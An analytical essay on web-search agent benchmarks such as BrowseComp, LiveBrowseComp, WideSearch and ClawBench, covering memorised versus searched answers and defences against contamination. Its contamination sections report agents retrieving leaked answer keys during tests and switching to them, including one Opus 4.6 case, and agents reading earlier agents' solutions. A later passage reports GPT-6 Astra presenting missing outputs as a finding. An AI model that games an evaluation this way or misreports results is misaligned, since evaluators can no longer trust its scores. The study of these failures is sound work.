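| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with this search engine than with none. The researchers argue that a good agent would keep a plausible answer when its searches turn up nothing, but that these agents use search to confirm their guesses.

But giving up an unconfirmed answer can be sensible. Suppose an agent recalls a title that has a 40% chance of being right. A search should find support for it 90% of the time if it is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. When the search finds none, the chance that the title is right falls to

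(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 7%

The agents could not know that the supporting pages had been removed. An agent without a better candidate should still submit its guess, since a blank scores zero, but the standard search instructions discouraged this with their requirement to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. In the closed-book test, the instructions were to make a best guess when uncertain. Repeating the second test with that guessing instruction would show how much of the fall comes from the wording.

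The result also suggests that agents don't just submit whatever they remember, as the closed-book scores alone might imply. If they did, removing the evidence would have lowered their scores only slightly. Agents seem to recall candidate answers and usually try to find a supporting page before submitting one.

The third test traced each query to the place where its key information first appeared. For every model examined, more than half of the queries relied on information from the model's own reasoning that had not yet appeared in any search result. Late in a run, the share rose above 60%. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time, from 24.7% for GLM 5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2.

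Starting a query from the model's own ideas can be a reasonable way to search, since good guesses speed up the work for people as well as agents. On the ferry question, an agent that can name a few Danish Olympic rowers would be right to look them up. *Explore Before Committing* (2026), which proposes a search method built around hypotheses, describes questions of this kind as requiring the agent to combine clues, identify candidates and verify them.

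The low use of evidence is more worrying, because an agent that ignores what it finds will not drop a wrong guess. But the measure may be too strict, since the same page can come up in several searches and an agent needs to use it only once.

### Splitting a score into memory and search

Tools raised MiniMax M2.5's BrowseComp score by 28.5 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 49.4. MiniMax still scored higher with tools, but only because its score without them was much higher.

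| | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without tools | 44.5% | 20.4% |
| Solved with tools | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| Not solved without tools | 55.5% | 79.6% |
| Share of those that search solved | 51% | 62% |

The last row shows the gain as a fraction of the questions the model had not already answered correctly. It suggests that DeepSeek is better at searching and, despite its lower total score, is the better choice for finding facts that no model has learned.

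The calculation assumes that each model, once it has tools, still solves every question it could solve without them. The experiment with the missing evidence gives some reason to doubt this, since a few misleading pages can talk an agent out of a correct answer. Let C be the share of questions a model solves without tools, T the share it solves with tools, and k the fraction of the first group that it still solves with tools. Search then solves

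(T − kC) / (1 − C)

of the questions that the model could not answer from memory. If both models keep everything they knew (k = 1), the results are 51% and 62%. If both lose a tenth of it, they are 59% and 65%. If both lose a fifth, the two models are level at 67%.

The models also had different questions left to solve. MiniMax had already answered more than twice as many from memory as DeepSeek, so its remaining questions were probably harder on average. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that neither model could answer without tools.

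According to the paper's appendix, DeepSeek ran the closed-book test with its thinking mode switched off, while the researchers left MiniMax's uncontrolled. This further weakens the comparison, because DeepSeek may be able to answer more than 20.4% of the questions from memory. If it could answer 30%, search would have solved 57% of the rest, and its lead over MiniMax would shrink from 11 points to about five.

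Anyone with the results for each question can avoid guessing k by setting aside the questions that a model solved in any closed-book attempt and calculating its accuracy with tools on the rest. Some memory still remains in the score, because closed-book tests detect only complete answers. For example, a model may be unable to answer the barnacle question without tools but may have memorized which marine biologists write novels.

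### Questions about the last 90 days

A more direct solution is to ask about events too recent for a model to have learned about. Each question in LiveBrowseComp depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the researchers built the set, though the answer itself can be older. An invented example is "Which novelist was born in the town closest to the strongest earthquake in a certain province in March 2026?" The novelist may have died a century ago, but the agent first has to find out where the earthquake struck.

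The researchers drew their starting facts from six constantly updated sources, covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. They removed anything well known, because a model can learn about a major news story within days through further training. For news, a language model scored each article on its audience, the fame of the people in it and its impact, and this filtering cut 459,000 articles to about 1,000. For films, the filter favoured those with hardly any votes and no box-office revenue. They also removed facts that might still change, such as league standings.

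Before writing any questions, each writer had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions, and could give up on a question only after spending at least two hours on it. They then wrote multi-step questions whose answers did not appear in the first three pages of search results.

Other people checked the finished questions in three ways. First, they visited every page in the writer's chain of evidence and examined the answers that four search agents gave in eight attempts each, to see whether a different answer also fitted the clues. Second, three people tried to solve each question, and it was dropped if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. Third, checkers looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones. If they found substitutes for all of them, the question did not depend on recent facts.

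Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The next table gives average accuracy over four attempts with tools.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
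| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro beats MiniMax by ten points here, which fits the earlier estimate that it is the better searcher. The researchers used no context management, so the scores are lower than an agent with a better scaffold would get. For example, Steel.dev lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.9% on BrowseComp. The comparison includes none of the models that have since passed 90% on BrowseComp.

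The abstract gives the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, and The Decoder repeats this, but the table shows drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points. The drops for nine of the 11 models fall within the stated range, and the other two models are both from DeepSeek.

The paper also overstates how much the ranking changes. Its abstract says that earlier rankings no longer reliably predict performance, yet the rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.74, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH is 0.87. With only 11 models and a margin of error of about five points on each LiveBrowseComp score, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

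Most of the difference comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which rises from last place to sixth. Its scores on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, 51.4% and 65.0%, match the developers' figures quoted in *EvoBrowseComp*, so they may come from DeepSeek's own tests rather than the scaffold that produced its LiveBrowseComp score. Recalculating from the table without this model gives BrowseComp a rank correlation of 0.92 with LiveBrowseComp, higher than its 0.86 with BrowseComp-ZH. The other ten models keep nearly the same order on recent questions as on old ones.

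### Whether memory explains the drop

The researchers attribute the lower scores to agents being less able to answer from memory, because people found the two sets about equally hard. A separate group of annotators, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions. They also needed a similar amount of time for both sets.

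For some models, though, memory cannot easily account for the whole drop. Suppose a model with tools always gets the questions right that it can answer from memory. Its accuracy on the remaining questions is then

(A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is its average accuracy with tools and C is again the share it solves without them. If it sometimes fails a question it knew, its accuracy on the others must be higher, so this is a minimum. For MiniMax the minimum is 29%, almost exactly its 28.0% on LiveBrowseComp, so memory could explain its entire drop. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro the minimum is 52%, but it scored only 38.3% on the recent questions. Complete answers from memory therefore explain at most ten of its 23 lost points, unless the closed-book test seriously underestimated its knowledge. To explain the whole drop, DeepSeek would have to know 37% of BrowseComp's answers instead of 20.4%.

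A later result suggests the same thing. Pang and colleagues report that their own 9-billion-parameter agent scored 61.6% on BrowseComp and 31.3% on LiveBrowseComp. A model that small has presumably memorized much less than one with a trillion parameters, yet its score also fell by about 30 points.

Partial knowledge probably explains some of the rest. An agent that knows roughly who worked with whom in the 1990s film industry can search more efficiently when a question is about that decade than when it is about last month.

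Recent pages may also be harder for search tools to find. A search engine may not have indexed a page from three weeks ago, and an obscure new film may have only one page about it, while an old one has fan sites and encyclopedia entries. Filtering for little-known facts makes this worse. A person can also use a website's own search form to sort earthquakes by date and strength, which may be awkward for an agent that mainly sends queries and opens addresses. All the models used the same search service, and the researchers acknowledge that another one might give different results.

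One way to tell these explanations apart would be to write a third set of questions from the same six sources, about equally obscure facts that are ten years old. If agents without tools failed those too, but agents with tools did much better than on the recent set, the age of the pages would be the likely cause. If agents with tools did equally badly on both sets, the problem would be obscurity.

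*EvoBrowseComp*, released in June 2026, is a partly independent check. Its software wrote 400 English and 400 Chinese questions whose answers depend on facts from 2026. With tools, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score in each language, 46.2% in English and 38.3% in Chinese. Without tools, it scored 9.0% in English and 14.0% in Chinese. People solved 22% of the questions they tried within two hours.

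This benchmark confirms that strong models do much worse on recent facts, but part of the gap comes from its limit of 40 tool calls, far fewer than in the runs behind most BrowseComp scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash hit the limit on 75.5% of the English questions at its maximum reasoning setting and scored 16.5%. At the next setting down, it hit the limit half as often and scored 34.5%. People also checked a sample of 400 questions and found a wrong fact, an ambiguity or a similar problem in 12.2% of them.

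A closed-book score of a few percent is weak evidence that a model has memorized anything. DeepSeek v3.2 came out in 2025, so it cannot have learned facts from 2026 in training, but without tools it still correctly answered 6.3% of the English questions and 10.3% of the Chinese ones. It may have inferred some answers from the older clues and guessed others.

A model trained in late 2026 may have read about the recent events that LiveBrowseComp asks about, so the closed-book test has to be repeated for every new model. *EvoBrowseComp* plans to replace its questions once a year and to remove any that most leading models can answer without tools. It does not plan to replace them more often, partly because one build took about 40,000 GPU-hours.

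### Answers that agents find during the test

An agent can also earn points by finding leaked answers while it searches, which Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), and recorded every source the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if one of those sources was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets.

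The agent found leaked answers to about 3.4% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% of SimpleQA and 2% to 4% of GPQA. In some runs it compared its own answer with the leaked one and switched. To check whether these questions were simply easier, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran them again, and accuracy on them fell by about 15 percentage points. That would lower the overall Humanity's Last Exam score by about half a point.

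The count misses copies on other sites. It also includes cases where an agent retrieved a page and gained nothing from it. Wang and colleagues therefore divide contamination into three types:

- *Benchmark metadata leakage*: the search results include a web address that contains a benchmark's name or belongs to a site known to host test questions.
- *Question-context leakage*: a page contains the wording of the question or the passage it came from, but not the answer.
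- *Explicit answer leakage*: a page contains both the question and its answer.

Software can detect the first type by matching addresses against a list. For the second, Wang and colleagues measured the longest piece of text shared by the page and the question. For the third, they asked a language model whether the page paired the exact question with the correct answer. In a manual check of part of one benchmark, this last method caught 83% of the real cases and raised no false alarms.

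They applied these methods to Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks. The agent retrieved an explicit answer for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian entrance exams that many revision websites reproduce. On the other five, the share was between 1% and 8%.

Only finding an explicit answer reliably helped the agent. On MedQA, its provisional answer was correct in 8% of cases just before it found the answer key and in 90% just after. Seeing a benchmark's name in the search results did not consistently raise accuracy, and seeing the question without the answer had mixed effects. A tester who counts every visit to a suspicious site as cheating will therefore overestimate how much leaked answers raised the score.

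Wang and colleagues report that contamination can raise a score by up to 4%. This figure seems to come from comparing the agent's score on a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam (24.8%) with its score on the questions in that set without any metadata leakage (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, and marking all three wrong would lower its score by two points.

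Leaving out the MedMCQA questions with leaked answers lowers accuracy from 87.3% to about 85%. If those questions were otherwise of average difficulty, the leaks added a little over two points to the score.

A high leakage rate can have little effect on a score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks cannot have added much. On a harder test, the same leakage rate could greatly inflate the score.

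Restricting an agent to reliable sources does not prevent leaked answers if the questions come from those sources. Valyu's search agent, which draws on curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on MedQA. But PubMedQA's questions come from PubMed articles, and Wang and colleagues give the agent's leakage rate on that benchmark as 78% in one place and 65% in another.

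### Leaked answers on BrowseComp

In March 2026, a month after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran an improved check on its BrowseComp logs. The check flagged 11 questions in the multi-agent run that the model had solved in an unintended way, and in at least one case the model had obtained the benchmark's answer key. Anthropic blocked more sites and reran the 11 questions. The model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

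For the single-agent run, Anthropic marked three flagged answers wrong without running the questions again. Marking an answer wrong is too harsh if the agent could have solved the question legitimately, as it apparently could in eight of the 11 multi-agent cases, but running the question again gives the agent an extra attempt that it doesn't get on other questions. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the multi-agent score would have fallen by 0.87 points instead of 0.24.

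The leaks that Anthropic found affect under 1% of BrowseComp's questions, while models can answer a fifth or more from memory, so memory is the bigger problem for this benchmark and this model. The leak figures cover only the cases that the check detected, and the original check had missed some. Other agents may also run into leaked answers more often, especially if nobody blocks the sites that host them.

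### Keeping agents away from the answers

Benchmark makers can encrypt the questions and answers before releasing them, or give them only to people who register. Both methods keep the plain text away from search engines and from the software that collects training data, until somebody posts a readable copy. Han and colleagues found open copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on Hugging Face, although the originals require registration. They also expect more capable agents to get past simple encryption.

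Another common precaution is a *canary string*, a unique text that the benchmark's makers put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. This works only if everyone who copies the benchmark keeps the string, and Han and colleagues saw copies where someone had removed it. The string also doesn't stop an agent from opening a copy of the benchmark online during a test.

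The main defence during the test itself is a blocklist. Pang and colleagues' scaffold rejects queries that mention a benchmark, removes known sources of leaks from the search results, and refuses to open addresses that are on those sites or contain a benchmark's name. Their blocklist includes dataset pages on Hugging Face and code repositories on GitHub.

A blocklist has to be narrow enough to leave the questions solvable. For example, the VERITAS question about which of Google's models produces a given hash can't be answered without Hugging Face. A blocklist will also miss answers on sites that nobody thought to include, such as a personal blog.

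A seemingly more thorough method is to block every page published after the benchmark. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. Later pages evidently helped, though some may have contained ordinary information rather than leaked answers. The filter also depends on the dates that websites supply. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that later information got through the date filters of both Google and DuckDuckGo.

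Testers therefore need to read the logs as well. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every run of Opus 4.6 for signs that it had found the answer on a page about the benchmark. People then read the flagged runs, and Anthropic counted confirmed cases as wrong. Pang and colleagues first search the logs for suspicious queries and web addresses, then have a language model check whether the page closely matches the question. They count a leak only if both steps detect it, which avoids false alarms but misses any leak from an address that doesn't look suspicious.

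An outsider needs the complete log to do this. Commercial research agents typically show only a summary and the pages they visited, so Wang and colleagues had to match those pages against the questions and confirm each leak by hand. Han and colleagues recommend that developers of open-source agents release full logs, but they suggest only summaries of each run for proprietary agents. They also warn that sharing logs can spread a benchmark's contents. Pang and colleagues found agents reading the published solutions of earlier agents. To limit this risk, a developer could share logs with auditors on request or encrypt them.

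A fixed corpus prevents agents from finding leaked answers during the test, as long as it doesn't contain the answer key and the agents have no other access to the web. Agents can still answer from memory.

Keeping the questions private protects against both memorized and leaked answers, at least at first. If the tester never publishes them, no website can list the answers, and developers cannot train on the answer key by accident. But outsiders cannot check a private answer key for errors, which are common enough to matter for high scores. The questions also become less private with use, because every run sends them to the model's operator and often sends parts of them to a search company.

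Closed-book tests cannot show whether a model that answers a BrowseComp question without tools knows the facts behind it or read the leaked answer in training, which Pang and colleagues call *internal leakage*. Private questions would also help estimate this leakage. A tester could write new inverted questions about facts as old and obscure as BrowseComp's, keep them private, and run the same model on both sets without tools. If the model solved 40% of BrowseComp and 15% of the new questions, much of the difference would probably come from leaked answers. If it solved 40% of both, its BrowseComp score would come from knowing the facts.

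## What a short-answer search test leaves out

Someone interested in the rower from the ferry question might ask an agent to list every novel he translated, write a report on his career, or order one of the books. BrowseComp cannot include requests like these, because each of its questions needs one short answer that stays the same for years. The table gives invented examples of the requests this rules out.

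| Left out | Example | Why it is hard to grade |
|---|---|---|
| Several answers | "Which novels did he translate?" | The reference list may be incomplete |
| No answer | "Which of his translations won a prize?", when none did | An agent that gave up early gives the same reply as one that searched thoroughly |
| Sources that disagree | Two obituaries give different years of birth | Either year may be right |
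| Unclear requests | "Find me something like that ferry novel" | The right reply depends on what the user meant |
| Long reports | "How did Danish publishers choose foreign novels in the 1960s?" | Two experts may want different things from the report |
| Actions on websites | "Order me a second-hand copy" | A successful run would buy the book |

BrowseComp's questions are all text, although a question about a photograph can have an answer that is just as easy to grade. BrowseComp also gives no credit for good citations or for admitting that a search failed. WebDetective scores such admissions separately.

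Short answers can be graded reliably. In *DeepSearchQA*, Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) call the single answer a deliberate and effective choice because it made automatic grading cheap and objective. Long answers often need human graders or complicated judge models. But Gupta and colleagues also say the format rewards finding one hard-to-find item, while many real tasks require finding everything that fits.

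### Complete lists and large tables

DeepSearchQA has 900 prompts in 17 fields. Some have a single answer, and others ask for every item that meets certain conditions. To compile such a list, the agent has to combine several sources, notice when two names refer to the same thing, and decide when to stop looking. Three reviewers researched each prompt without seeing the reference answer, and Gupta and colleagues dropped prompts that proved ambiguous.

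Let S be the set of items the agent submits and G the reference set. The main score is

F1 = 2 × |S ∩ G| / (|S| + |G|)

The rower translated eleven novels. An agent that lists ten titles, nine of them correct, has an F1 of 18/21, or 86%. An agent that lists all eleven plus eleven wrong ones still scores 67%, so F1 penalizes extra wrong answers fairly lightly. Gupta and colleagues therefore also report how often the list is exactly right, and neither of these lists would count.

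| System | Exactly right | Complete, with wrong extras | Nothing right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 8.1% | 14.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 6.6% | 19.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.6% | 9.9% | 12.8% | 76.9% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 11.7% | 20.1% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 40.2% |

Gemini Deep Research gave partly right answers to almost a quarter of the prompts, either missing some items or adding wrong ones. A test with one answer per question cannot record partly right answers like these.

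Tools probably account for some of the differences between systems. Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly below Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much cheaper model that got 25.9% of the lists exactly right. Gupta and colleagues attribute the low scores at the bottom of their ranking to a threshold that smaller models fail to reach, but Opus 4.5 is not a small model. In another case, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly held all the data, but stopped after reporting that it could not open Excel files. A scaffold that opens spreadsheets would have solved that problem.

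*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires much longer lists. Each of its 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, specifies the columns of a table, and the agent has to find the rows and fill in every cell. One task is to list all the concerts a singer gave over 15 years. Looking up one concert is easy, but the reference table has 533 rows and five columns, and the agent has to complete it without a mistake.

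A table counts as a success only if it is complete and every cell is right. If an agent fills each of the 2,665 cells in the concert table with 99.9% accuracy, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of success is

0.999^2,665 = 7%

It would need about 99.97% accuracy per cell to succeed half the time.

In 2025, the best system that Wong and colleagues tested completed 5.1% of the tables, and most systems completed almost none. People working alone completed 20%. With enough retries, however, the agents' F1 on individual cells came close to 80%. A table with three wrong cells out of 2,665 counts as a failure, though an analyst would still find it useful. Later work therefore reports several measures. *WideSeek-R1* (2026), for example, runs each task four times and reports F1 for cells and rows as well as the success rate.

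Such long answers are also hard for the test's makers to get right. Wong and colleagues assigned each reference table to one annotator, and a person working alone usually makes at least one mistake. They report that several people checking each other's work can reach nearly 100%, so the finished tables are probably mostly sound. Their check for memorized answers is weaker, because they dropped a task only if a model without tools produced the complete, correct table. A model may still be able to produce most of a table without searching.

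*DeepWideSearch* (2025) combines both kinds of difficulty. A task of this kind might require the agent to identify the rower from clues and then list his translations with their authors, publishers and dates. The set has 220 tasks, according to *A-MapReduce* (2026), and the agents in the original study succeeded on 2.39% of them on average. Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so neither this figure nor the 5.1% on WideSearch is a good guide to what they can do now.

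### Questions that need images

*BrowseComp-V3* (2026) has 300 questions, each with one or more images. The agent may have to crop part of a photograph, search for similar pictures, and compare what it finds with the text of a web page. The answers average two or three words. All the evidence has to be available through public search tools, which excludes videos and private documents.

The test also gives credit for intermediate steps. Its writers divided each question into sub-goals, and the process score is

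process score = sub-goals achieved / all sub-goals

If the ferry question came with a photograph of the rower, its sub-goals might be to identify him, find the list of his translations, and pick out the novelist who ran a ferry. An agent that met all three sub-goals but chose the wrong one of her two books would get a high process score, whereas on BrowseComp it would get no credit.

People with PhD-level expertise and up to 30 minutes per question answered 68.0% of the questions correctly and achieved 82.9% of the sub-goals. GPT-5.2 answered 36.0% of the questions correctly in the benchmark's own scaffold, OmniSeeker, and 39.1% in ChatGPT. With 300 questions, the margin of error is over five points, so the two scores are effectively equal. The scaffold made a large difference in individual subjects, though. GPT-5.2 answered 50% of the 50 science questions correctly in OmniSeeker but only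 26% in ChatGPT, while on technology it scored 28% in OmniSeeker and 48% in ChatGPT.

A high process score does not always mean that an agent searched well. Without any tools, Gemini 3 Flash achieved 40.8% of the sub-goals, from memory or from the images. OmniSeeker raised this to only 47.4%, although it nearly doubled the share of correct final answers, from 12.0% to 23.7%. Most of this model's process score therefore came from sub-goals it could achieve without searching. A closed-book run is as useful for interpreting partial credit as it is for interpreting final answers.

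The most common errors came from misreading images or failing to connect them to the right thing. Stronger models made fewer of these mistakes and struggled most with planning over many steps. OmniSeeker allowed only 20 rounds per question, so a larger search budget might have helped them.

### Tasks on real websites

An agent that finds a book may still be unable to buy it. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, including purchases, bookings and job applications. Most older tests on live websites only require the agent to look something up.

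Letting an agent order real goods hundreds of times would be expensive, so Zhang and colleagues intercept the last step. Suppose the task is to apply to join a rowing club, using personal details from a supplied file. A person first completes the form to show which request submits it. When the agent submits the form, software in the browser records the data and blocks the request before it reaches the club. Everything before that step happens on the real website. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that require a code sent to a phone, an identity document, or a payment that they could not intercept safely.

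Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks, the most of the eight models tested. Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1%, GLM-5 24.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 9.8% and GPT-5.4 6.5%. There were 68 tasks that no model completed, although a person had completed each one to provide the reference run.

Some of these failures have little to do with finding information. Some websites block automated visitors. Agents also often reached the final confirmation page but did not submit the form, perhaps because safety training makes models cautious about actions they cannot undo. GPT-5.4 gave up unusually early. It averaged 13 tool calls per task, compared with 42 for Qwen 3.5, and it quit 85 of its 153 runs.

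Grading is much harder here than on BrowseComp. The judge model, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares recordings of the agent's run and the person's run to determine whether the agent completed the task. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 93.5% of Sonnet's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. The judge passed ten of GPT-5.4's runs and the reviewers passed 13, but they disagreed on 23, so they never passed the same run. A judge that failed every GPT-5.4 run would have matched the reviewers more often, on 91.5% of runs.

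Both counts are low, so GPT-5.4 still did badly by either measure. For Sonnet, the judge counted 51 passes and the reviewers counted 53, with 47 in common. The overall scores therefore seem roughly right, but the judge is not a reliable guide to which tasks GPT-5.4 can do.

### How well BrowseComp predicts the other scores

The published correlations compare BrowseComp only with BrowseComp-ZH and LiveBrowseComp, which closely resemble it. For tests in other formats, the best available evidence comes from models tested on both BrowseComp and the other benchmark. The *LiveBrowseComp* study tested four of the ClawBench models on BrowseComp, without context management.

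| Model | BrowseComp | ClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 9.8% |
| GLM-5 | 59.0% | 24.2% |

The model with the highest BrowseComp score has the lowest ClawBench score. The rank correlation is −0.4, but this means very little with four models. Even with eight, a rank correlation would have to be above about 0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance. But the gap between Sonnet and GPT-5.4 on ClawBench is much too large to be chance, and it could not have been predicted from their BrowseComp scores.

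That gap may reflect how the two models behave in one scaffold more than how well they can use websites. All eight models ran in the same scaffold, OpenClaw, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a different one could change the results. Instructions that told GPT-5.4 to keep going and submit the form might have raised its score considerably. In OpenAI's own tests, its newer models do well at operating a computer, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 72.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0. Those scores don't show what GPT-5.4 could have done, but they make a lasting weakness in OpenAI's models unlikely.

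DeepSearchQA is closer to BrowseComp, and limited evidence suggests that systems that score higher on one also score higher on the other. GPT-5 scored 54.9% on BrowseComp and OpenAI's Deep Research scored 51.5%. On DeepSearchQA, GPT-5 also led the o3 version of Deep Research, by 59.4% to 44.2%. These are only two systems, and Deep Research may have changed between the tests. The ranking on DeepSearchQA can also depend on the measure, since GPT-5 gave more exactly correct lists than Gemini 3 Pro but had a lower F1.

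Progress in text search seems to carry over only partly to images. The older o4-mini scored about 26% on both BrowseComp and BrowseComp-V3. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 77.9% on BrowseComp, while GPT-5.2 scored 36.0% on BrowseComp-V3 in the same scaffold as o4-mini. This comparison overstates the gap, because GPT-5.2 Pro is a stronger version of the model and its BrowseComp run probably allowed far more than 20 rounds. Still, reading a photograph is a separate skill, and a text-only test gives developers no reason to improve it.

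In the summer of 2025, the best BrowseComp score was 68.9% and the best WideSearch score was 5.1%. Comparing that 5.1% with a BrowseComp score of over 90% from late 2026 would make the gap look wider, but part of the difference would come from more than a year of progress. Much of the 2025 gap also comes from the grading. An agent that finds almost every fact can do very well on single questions and still fail nearly every table.

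A tester could separate these causes by running about a dozen current models on all five tests, with the same scaffold and search budget, and publishing the results for each question. The tester should then repeat this with a second scaffold, since a model that does badly with both probably lacks the skill.

### Whether the questions are too contrived

Gupta and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks are either saturated or too contrived to represent what users need. BrowseComp can seem contrived because few people would know, for example, that a novelist ran a ferry and that her translator rowed at the Olympics, but not know the book's title.

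Wong and colleagues started with quite different questions, which came from actual users in fields such as finance, education and healthcare. They describe requests for large amounts of simple information as common. One example asks for the minimum grades that 16 universities require for a master's degree. The user knows which universities they mean but doesn't want to visit 16 websites.

But test makers also have to edit real requests. Many of the original questions were vague or ambiguous, so annotators chose the usable ones and rewrote them. The agent therefore doesn't have to work out what the user wants, which may be the hardest part. Wong and colleagues also require answers that don't depend on place, ideology or culture, so their test still excludes most disputed subjects. DeepSearchQA often specifies which source to use, such as a particular statistics agency, to avoid disagreements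 between sources.

The newer questions aren't always more natural, either. To answer one DeepSearchQA prompt, an agent must identify which best-selling game consoles were not portable, had a 32-bit processor, and came from a company whose assets exceeded a certain number of yen. *DeepWideSearch* acknowledges that its questions differ slightly from real ones. And people do ask questions like BrowseComp's when they have forgotten the name of a film or book.

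A better test of the objection is whether agents still struggle to find information when the questions sound natural. For *LAKEQA*, Wang and colleagues had reviewers check that each of the 1,007 questions reads like something an expert would ask. In their example, the agent must compare violence in small-class elementary schools around one part of Brooklyn, which a parent or journalist might well want to know. The answers are short, but each depends on an average of about 13 documents from a collection of roughly 40 million Wikipedia pages and US government files. GPT-5.2 got 18.4% of the questions exactly right, and most failures happened because agents never found or opened the documents they needed.

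So natural wording does not make the search easy, and the skill BrowseComp is meant to measure is useful beyond its own odd questions. The objection is stronger when applied to the mix of tasks. A benchmark made up entirely of questions about single hidden facts gives no weight to lists, reports or unclear requests. Deciding how much weight each deserves would require counting what people actually ask research agents to do, and examples chosen by benchmark makers are a poor substitute.

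### Scores on real research work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. GPT-6 Astra had scored 91.5% on BrowseComp the month before. A second round followed in November with six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. None of them met the staff standard on any task, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

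GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% on BrowseComp is the share of questions it got entirely right, while its 65% at Epoch is the share of criteria it met on a typical task. Somebody would still have had to correct the Epoch result before using it. The closest equivalent of a BrowseComp score in the November round is the share of tasks that a model completed to the required standard, which was zero.

That score of zero is partly due to the choice of tasks. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try. Removing the tasks that models can do leaves mostly tasks they fail, and BrowseComp similarly kept only questions that the models of early 2025 failed. Much of Epoch's work also has little to do with searching. For example, Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a graphic, which is unrelated to how well it finds facts.

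One of the October failures does involve checking whether a surprising result is real or comes from a mistake in the method, a research skill that BrowseComp leaves out. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. On BrowseComp, the agent can assume that an answer exists and that the clues are correct. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, and BrowseComp's questions are about as clearly defined as a task can be.

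A model can also do well on one kind of professional work and badly on another. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. A single BrowseComp score cannot show such differences. Someone choosing an agent for a particular job would learn more by giving the leading models 20 or 30 past tasks from that job and having the people who normally do the work grade the results.
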